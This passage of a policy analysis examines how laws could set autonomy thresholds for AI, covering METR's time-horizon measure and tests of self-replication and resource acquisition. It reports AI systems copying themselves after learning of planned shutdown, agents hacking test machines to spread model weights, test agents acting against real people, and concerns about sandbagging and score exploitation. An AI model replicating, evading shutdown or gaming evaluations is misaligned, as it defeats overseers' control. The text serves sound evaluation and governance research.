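Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Because the threshold depends on what a model is permitted to access as well as what it is capable of, a company could move a model below it by reducing that access, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

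Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that Anthropic's monitoring and access controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company considers more likely. Anthropic rated the overall risk low, up from very low in its previous report.

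METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

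The review was light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Such terms give reviewers some reason to soften their criticism, so the severity of their published criticism makes it more credible.

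An assurance based on a model's limited capability weakens as models get stronger, so someone has to notice when the limit no longer holds. METR doubted Anthropic's methods for doing this. More broadly, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify.

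### When the regulated company controls the trigger

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the risk reports and can request an outside review. Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December.

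Laws such as California's SB 53 let a state enforce the framework that a large developer publishes, but they may not cover every promise in the developer's safety documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI similarly uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements based on compute thresholds and its *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, which can go beyond the law. A company could therefore set a stricter autonomy threshold in its voluntary policy than in the document a state can enforce.

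Anthropic's November decision is evidence that a company can find that it has crossed its own threshold. By then, however, Anthropic had dropped its rule that a model must be held back until the safeguards its capabilities require are in place. Crossing the threshold now leads mostly to plans, including plans for better security and fuller records of AI development. The company must also get an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on a model past the threshold. A law could let companies improve their tests but set the consequences itself, and could bar a company from applying a new definition to a model it is already assessing.

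## METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy

The time horizon is the leading candidate for a numerical autonomy trigger in legislation. For example, a statute could cover any model with a 50% horizon above eight hours, meaning that it completes more than half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. METR, which developed the measure, tests models from many companies on the same tasks. An outsider with access to the tasks and the model could repeat the test, but could hardly do the same for the companies' own thresholds for the pace of AI research.

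*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people, so a model might need only two hours for an eight-hour task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. In a truly long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

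### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person one to 30 seconds. Most of the others take one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine learning tasks take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

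People with an average of about five years' relevant experience then made timed attempts at the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two successful attempts took two and eight hours, the length would be four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

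Next, AI agents, each consisting of a model and a scaffold, made about eight attempts at every task. Software scored the attempts, and each counted as a success or a failure. If a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represented human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The calculation finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16.

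METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope (β) of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 65% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks.

The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore be completely reliable at a dangerous task that takes people longer than its horizon.

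### From two seconds to a working week

In the original results, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It found that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released soon after *Time Horizon 1.1*.

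| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

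*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, about two doublings more than a 40-hour week, so at that pace models would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2027. That is two years earlier than the central projection in the 2025 paper.

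METR now relies on evidence other than time horizons for some judgements about the strongest models. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic.

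### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

A statute would have to specify a success rate, and the choice greatly affects the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The formula gives a similar ratio. For a success rate of 80%, β(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.6, the 50% horizon h is then about five times the 80% horizon t.

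Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 3.2 hours. A law with an eight-hour threshold would cover the model if the threshold applied to the 50% horizon, but not if it applied to the 80% horizon. If horizons doubled every four months, the developer's newer models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in a little over five months.

The success rate used to measure a time horizon should depend on the danger. A business that lets an agent run its payroll needs it to succeed nearly every time, but an agent trying to copy itself to another server may need to succeed only once, provided nobody notices the failures. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 73% of the time. This calculation overstates the danger when a model fails a particular task every time, as GPT-5 often did, but a 50%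 horizon still suits this kind of risk better than an 80% one.

Very high success rates are too hard to measure to serve as legal thresholds. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) calculated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The scoring would also need to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%, so its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

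### When the interval includes the threshold

A regulator must also decide how to handle uncertainty in a single score. Suppose a model has an estimated horizon of 10 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 20 hours, and the legal threshold is 8 hours. An interval extending a factor of two in each direction is typical, according to a March note by METR (2026).

The chance that the true horizon exceeds eight hours is about 74%, assuming that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve and that the regulator had no earlier reason to favour one value over another. A factor of two is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.693 / 1.96 = 0.354 in natural logarithms. The ten-hour estimate is ln(10/8) = 0.223 above the eight-hour threshold, or 0.63 standard deviations, and 74% of a bell curve lies above a point that far below its centre.

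The law could compare the eight-hour threshold with the lower bound, the estimate or the upper bound. The table applies each rule to the invented model and to two real ones. The last column gives the estimate at which the duty would start to apply if a model's interval ran from half the estimate to double it.

| Figure that must exceed 8 hours | Invented model, 10 hours (5 to 20) | Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | Opus 4.6, 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Estimate needed |
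|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | No duty | No duty | No duty | 16 hours |
| Estimate | Duty | No duty | Duty | 8 hours |
| Upper bound | Duty | Duty | Duty | 4 hours |

An upper-bound rule would cover a model with an estimated horizon just above four hours, even though the chance that its true horizon exceeded eight hours would be only about 2.5%. A lower-bound rule would not apply until that chance reached 97.5%, at an estimate of about 16 hours. Going from four hours to 16 takes two doublings, so at a pace of one doubling every 131 days, the duty would start almost nine months later under the lower-bound rule.

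The rules would also give developers different incentives. Under a lower-bound rule, a developer would benefit from a small, noisy test because a wide interval keeps the lower bound down. Under an upper-bound rule, a developer whose model was really below the threshold would have reason to pay for more testing. But when a test has as few hard tasks left as METR's did by early 2026, an upper-bound rule would cover almost every leading model.

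The published intervals leave out some sources of error. In its March note, METR found that other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% cut would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.8. The same curves could as much as double the 80% horizons. METR (2026) reports that correcting a calculation mistake had already lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

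In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

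METR argues that the trend is more reliable than any single score. If the test happens to include unusually easy tasks, it overstates every model's horizon but barely changes the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Different treatments of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This should reassure forecasters more than lawmakers, because a legal threshold depends on a particular model's horizon.

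A law could avoid part of the problem by comparing each new model with a named reference model on the same tasks, because errors common to both would largely cancel out. The reference model would have to stay available for testing. METR could not run its revised test on some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

### Whose working hours count

A threshold set in human hours depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A fix that took a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer from 27 minutes to about an hour and a half. The AI agents succeeded as often as one would predict from the contractors' times, but less often than one would predict from the maintainers' times.

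METR therefore recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project could do in two hours. A law referring only to "a skilled engineer's week" would leave room for a large dispute over whether the engineer already knew the code.

The human times are least reliable for long tasks, where a legal threshold would probably fall. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours in its January set, and it estimated the rest. In the original data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks outside the very short set, and the failures did not affect the official times. ErnestScribbler calculates that taking failed attempts into account would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A six-hour estimate would then become 7.7 to 8.8 hours, which could put a model over an eight-hour threshold.

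Human time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for an AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that people can quickly solve some simple spatial reasoning puzzles that AI systems cannot, while AI systems can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time.

### New tasks, another scaffold or a larger budget

METR's estimate of the same model's time horizon can change when METR revises its tasks. Its January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 2.3 hours to 3.6 and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A law with a three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old tasks and covered it under the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the original ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

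Fixing the task set in law would prevent such shifts, but the tasks would soon become too easy, like any fixed benchmark. Developers could also train on any tasks that became public. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. A regulator that replaced tasks regularly could retest a few older models each time to check that the threshold still represented the same level of autonomy.

Testing software can also affect the estimate. In January METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes are well within the intervals, and METR found statistically significant differences only for o3 and GPT-4o, which did slightly better with Vivaria. But METR chose both set-ups for general use, and a company that spent months building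 a scaffold for one kind of work could see a larger improvement.

METR limits the tokens and time an agent may use on each attempt, then checks whether the token limit was high enough. A legal test would need limits that reflect what a determined user could afford, or it could understate the risk from a model that improves with more inference. Testers also have to look for agents that pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR flags suspicious attempts with automated searches, and several people review them. An agent that deliberately underperformed would get a score that is too low.

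### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly concern software, while much real work involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that nobody has fully specified. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common inference that growing horizons mean AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

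METR has tested some of these limitations. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In later METR work, agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Code that passes every automatic test can still need many corrections before a company would use it.

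METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so a single eight-hour threshold for software would be a poor guide to a model's autonomy in another field. In some fields a horizon may not be meaningful, because task length, measured in human time, is too weak a predictor of which tasks models will fail. METR leaves a field out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

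Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that require judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

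These limitations matter less for some dangers than for others. An agent can usually check whether it has broken into a computer or started a copy of itself, much as it can check its results in METR's tests. Running a business for a month requires more judgement about what to do next. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore more informative about hacking than about whether an AI could sustain itself by earning money, though it measures neither directly.

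### Autonomy in everyday use

AI agents look much less capable in data from companies' own work than in METR's tests. In November OpenAI reported how well its agents did on tasks its researchers had assigned them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives success rates of 46% on research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% on checking training runs. The agents failed 75% of complex programming tasks involved in running models. An average horizon would hide most of that variation.

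Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in practice. Naam projects that the leading model's 80% horizon on METR-style tasks was 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from a METR measurement. When Naam compared the same models in both settings, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some assignments inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, which can make an 80% success rate unattainable even on short tasks. But a difference of thirtyfold or more would still be far larger than the statistical error in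 METR's scores. A model could exceed an eight-hour threshold on METR's tasks and fall far below it on the company's own work.

Other evidence suggests that models fall short at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that fails this standard could still be dangerous, since an agent that writes mediocre reports might be good at finding weaknesses in software.

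Companies can also record how people use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. A regulator could ask for more specific figures, such as how long agents run before someone intervenes or what share of their actions a person approves. These figures would show how much freedom companies give their agents, but they would be poor thresholds for capability. A faster chip shortens the running time, and a cautious company may check on a very capable agent every few minutes.

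### Using a horizon in law

Policymakers already use METR's results as evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. A legally binding time horizon would require more detail, because an enforceable rule would have to specify the tasks, the human completion times, the scaffold, the inference budget and the success rate, and state whether the estimate or one end of its confidence interval counts.

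A legal duty based on time horizons would also require testing every model it might cover. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't promise to test every important model. Its results page at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. A regulator would need its own testers or a contract with an outside group, and could use training compute to decide which models to test first.

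A fixed horizon threshold, like a fixed compute threshold, would cover more models every year. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow almost sevenfold in a year, so a threshold that only the best model crossed at first would soon cover many others. This wider coverage would be appropriate if lawmakers chose eight hours because models above that level can do a particular kind of damage, but they would have to keep raising the threshold if they wanted only to single out the most advanced models.

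## Tests of self-replication and resource acquisition

A time horizon measured on software tasks is only weak evidence of whether a model could copy itself to other computers or pay for its own servers. Researchers have built separate tests for these abilities, and scientists have proposed an international rule against unapproved self-replication. The tests and proposals define replication differently, so the same model can count as self-replicating under one definition but not another.

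### From a test to a proposed prohibition

ARC Evals, which later became METR, introduced tests of self-replication and resource acquisition to AI evaluation. In early 2023 it tested whether GPT-4 could do either and found the model ineffective at both. Its researchers then began using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to new obstacles.

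Leading AI companies briefly used replication as a trigger in their own safety frameworks, and scientists proposed a rule for everyone. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve this and assist with it. This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross it, and governments would register models above certain compute or capability thresholds. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

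A larger campaign began at the UN in September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. According to the encyclopaedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the campaign's letter does not call for specific lines but suggests a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility. Fast Company South Africa (2025) lists "self-replication without oversight" as an example of a red line and says developers would have to prove in advance, with independent verification, that their systems would not cross the lines.

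The Chinese standards body TC260 warned in its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework that AI systems could in future obtain outside resources and replicate themselves. A later TC260 text, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, describes a trend towards "recursive self-improvement". Both passages describe dangers without prohibiting anything.

### An ability, an act or a lack of permission

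*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends a threshold for any model "capable of self-replication or self-exfiltration", where exfiltration means secretly transferring itself off its developer's computers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines self-replication more narrowly, as models making new copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so.

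| Source | What the wording covers | Role of permission |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | An ability | Humans must approve the copying and also assist |
| Example in Fast Company South Africa | A behaviour, capability or action | Copying is acceptable under oversight |
| TC260's 2024 framework | A future risk, with no prohibition | Not stated |
| Raman and colleagues | An ability | None |
| AISI | An act | A prompt to replicate takes the act outside the definition |

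The Beijing statement's lines on replication and deception concern what a system is "able to" do, but its line on power-seeking concerns the actions a system takes. Read strictly, the replication line would forbid a model that could copy itself without approval, even if it never did. A looser reading would allow the model if its developer's controls made unapproved copying impossible.

AISI's definition has a different gap because it excludes copying that a model is prompted to do. If a criminal tells a stolen model to spread across the internet, its copies would not count as self-replication, although they would be just as hard to shut down as copies made unprompted.

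Ordinary cloud software already copies AI systems, which complicates all these wordings. When more people use a chatbot, a program called an autoscaler starts the model on extra machines without a person approving each copy. Most of the wordings would probably not cover this, because the model plays no part in the decision.

A coding agent that manages a company's servers is a harder case. Suppose traffic rises overnight and the agent starts two more copies of the model it runs on. A rule against the ability to self-replicate would have covered this agent before it did anything, along with many other competent coding agents, while a rule against the act would cover it once it started the copies. If the rule covered only unapproved copying, the company could point to the permission it gave the agent in advance. But the Beijing wording also requires human assistance, and nobody helped with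 these two copies. A statute could avoid the problem by exempting copies that run on accounts the operator controls, stay within a limit the operator has set, and can be switched off by the operator at any time.

### RepliBench

AISI's RepliBench divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the files of parameters needed to run it), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. Some of its 20 evaluations involve the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret.

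AISI has published a trend for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

An average score can be misleading. A model that always succeeded at seven of the 11 evaluations and always failed the other four would score 64%, but it might be unable to replicate if the four failures included every test of persistence. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents. Outside a test, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and AISI considered success under real conditions unlikely. That judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it predates the strongest models of 2026.

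### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models could replicate themselves. They told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then left it to work alone. A trial succeeded if the copy had the same functions as the original and kept running separately from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine, and neither refused in any trial. In some failed trials, the Llama system started a dummy program instead of the model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

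Both models fall below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pan and colleagues list about 15 trillion training tokens for the Llama model and 18 trillion for the Qwen model, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate. If the results showed a dangerous ability, the threshold would have missed it in both models.

Critics replied that the task required little more than copying files, checking port numbers and writing simple scripts. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any AI. The agents also started with access to their own files, and they did not have to steal weights from a guarded server, earn money or hide from anyone.

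A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), tested 32 systems, and 11 replicated themselves at least once. The agent now had to pass an authentication step to reach the target device, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the program that lets it act. Everything still took place in virtual environments on a server the researchers controlled. The study therefore mainly shows that models can install and start themselves on a machine they can reach. It provides little evidence about whether they could pay for a machine or stay hidden on it.

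Pan and colleagues also reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task encountered information that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instruction to do so. The researchers had built the scenario to test for this behavior. AISI later reported finding no evidence so far of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

Ten trials per system are too few for a legal test. One model with about 14 billion parameters succeeded once in ten trials. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had the ability too. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

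OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions about o1, o3-mini and Gemini by testing separate sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that end-to-end tests reveal more, and that neither company published enough about its scaffold for others to repeat the work. The scaffold Pan's team used made the model plan three steps ahead. The team tested mostly downloadable models, because a copy of an agent that uses o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers. Both sets of results could be correct, since they concern different models and tasks.

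Requiring a copy to be separate from the original is useful for legislation. An agent that starts ten helpers through a developer's paid service has not replicated itself under this definition, because they all stop if the developer turns off its servers.

### Breaking into other machines

Unlike the Fudan tests, the 2026 experiments included breaking into the target computer. Euronews (2026) reports on a study by the US group Palisade Research, whose agents hacked machines on a test network, copied a model onto them and used the new copy to continue the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts to spread the weights of a downloadable Qwen model, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in up to 33% of attempts, while an earlier-generation Qwen model with 122 billion did so in 6% to 19%. The number of parameters was therefore a poor guide to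 this ability.

Euronews describes the study as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, but the Fudan researchers had already described their own work that way. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that Palisade deliberately made its target machines vulnerable. The experts it consulted were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking methods than about AI spreading on its own.

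In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether a model could spread without access to a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

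*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Passing debugging notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate for installing the model from 45% to as much as 84%.

The researchers also manually set up a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling over a period of days. But it would have no central point where anyone could switch it off, and a regulator that monitored only large data centres would not see it.

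Neither model copied itself in these tests. Opus 4.6 spread a Qwen model, and GLM-5.2 spread a model much smaller than itself. The Beijing statement covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would probably not cover a strong model that spreads a weaker one. A law could instead cover an AI system that installs and runs any model without authorisation. It would need the authorisation condition because installing a downloadable model on a customer's computer is ordinary work for a coding agent.

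### Acquiring money and computing power

The leading models did best in AISI's tests at obtaining resources, but this is also the part of replication that looks most like normal business. A company may want an agent to compare cloud prices, rent a server and pay the bill. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions such as asset transfers, while earlier ones were more often limited to reading and analysing data. AISI studied only public listings and did not check whether each tool worked as its publisher described.

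A duty triggered by the mere ability to buy computing power would therefore cover many commercial agents. Lawmakers could narrow it to resources that the operator has not approved or cannot take back. An agent that spends a $500 budget on its operator's cloud account leaves the operator in control. If it opens an account under a false identity and pays with money it earned elsewhere, the operator may not know that the account exists. A test would have to measure spending, earning and passing identity checks separately, because a model that can spend a supplied budget may not be able to earn money or pass an identity check.

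### A model that passes three tests out of four

Suppose a law attaches duties to any model that has "demonstrated autonomous replication", and a model passes RepliBench-style tests of obtaining resources and weights and installing itself, but fails the tests of persistence. In ordinary language, it has demonstrated three components of replication, but not replication itself. Whether the duties apply would depend on how the law treats the components.

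| Rule | The model that passes three tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It must pass every component | No duty | Someone else may supply the missing step |
| Any one component is enough | Duty | Many ordinary agents can rent a server |
| It must complete the whole chain | No duty unless it succeeds end to end | A realistic test is dangerous, and a developer may never run one |

With a pass mark of 50% for each component, the first rule can treat similar models very differently. If a model gets one attempt at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the chain is the product of its four scores. A model that scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% has a 10% chance, and a model that scores 60% on each has a 13% chance. The rule would cover only the second model, although their chances are close.

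In a study described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, an agent found security weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time with the help of some ready-made tools. Its overall success rate was the product of the three, about 37%. If the pass mark were 50%, the agent would pass a test of each step but fail an end-to-end test.

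Component scores can also mislead because the importance of each component depends on the model and on whether people help it. Stealing weights may be the hardest step for a model kept on guarded servers, but it is trivial for a model that anyone can download. A model that is bad at earning money could still spread if a criminal paid for the servers. A law that covered only models able to complete every component would wrongly assume that they always act without human help.

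*SOCK* (2025), a five-task benchmark intended to become a standard, calculates a single replication score. A regulator could use that score to compare models, but would still need the separate results to know which step had stopped a model and whether someone could easily complete that step for it.

The any-component rule is too broad for strict duties but could work for mild ones. Raman and colleagues suggest placing the threshold "several levels prior" to actual self-replication to leave a margin of safety, and they accept that crossing some thresholds should lead to closer risk management rather than an immediate halt. A developer whose model passed one component might have to report the result and test the others. The developer could then have to strengthen protection against theft once the model passed the components that an outsider could not easily supply, or completed the chain in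 isolation.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses autonomous replication as its example of a capability threshold that could trigger a halt in development or new security measures. It rates the technology for defining capability thresholds as medium readiness, meaning that it needs significant effort before real use, and compute thresholds as high readiness.

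### The danger of an end-to-end test

The most convincing test of self-replication would be to give a model internet access and see whether it could set up copies of itself that its testers could not shut down. No responsible tester could run this test, because if the model succeeded, the test would have caused the accident that the law is meant to prevent.

Tests on the open internet can go wrong even when they aren't testing for self-replication or resource acquisition. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. The agents had internet access, and AISI had disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a single challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering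 it, but a model told to replicate might have left working copies elsewhere by then.

Testers therefore use substitutes. The Fudan researchers moved from two networked computers to an isolated machine, and the Anthropic researchers had GLM-5.2 spread across an isolated network. A developer could object that success against eight prepared machines does not prove its model could survive on the internet, where defenders patch weaknesses and cloud companies close suspicious accounts. A law with an end-to-end trigger would have to state in advance that success in an isolated network is enough, and specify how well defended the machines must be, what tools and money the model starts with, and how long its copies must keep running.

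## Whether developers or models can lower a test result

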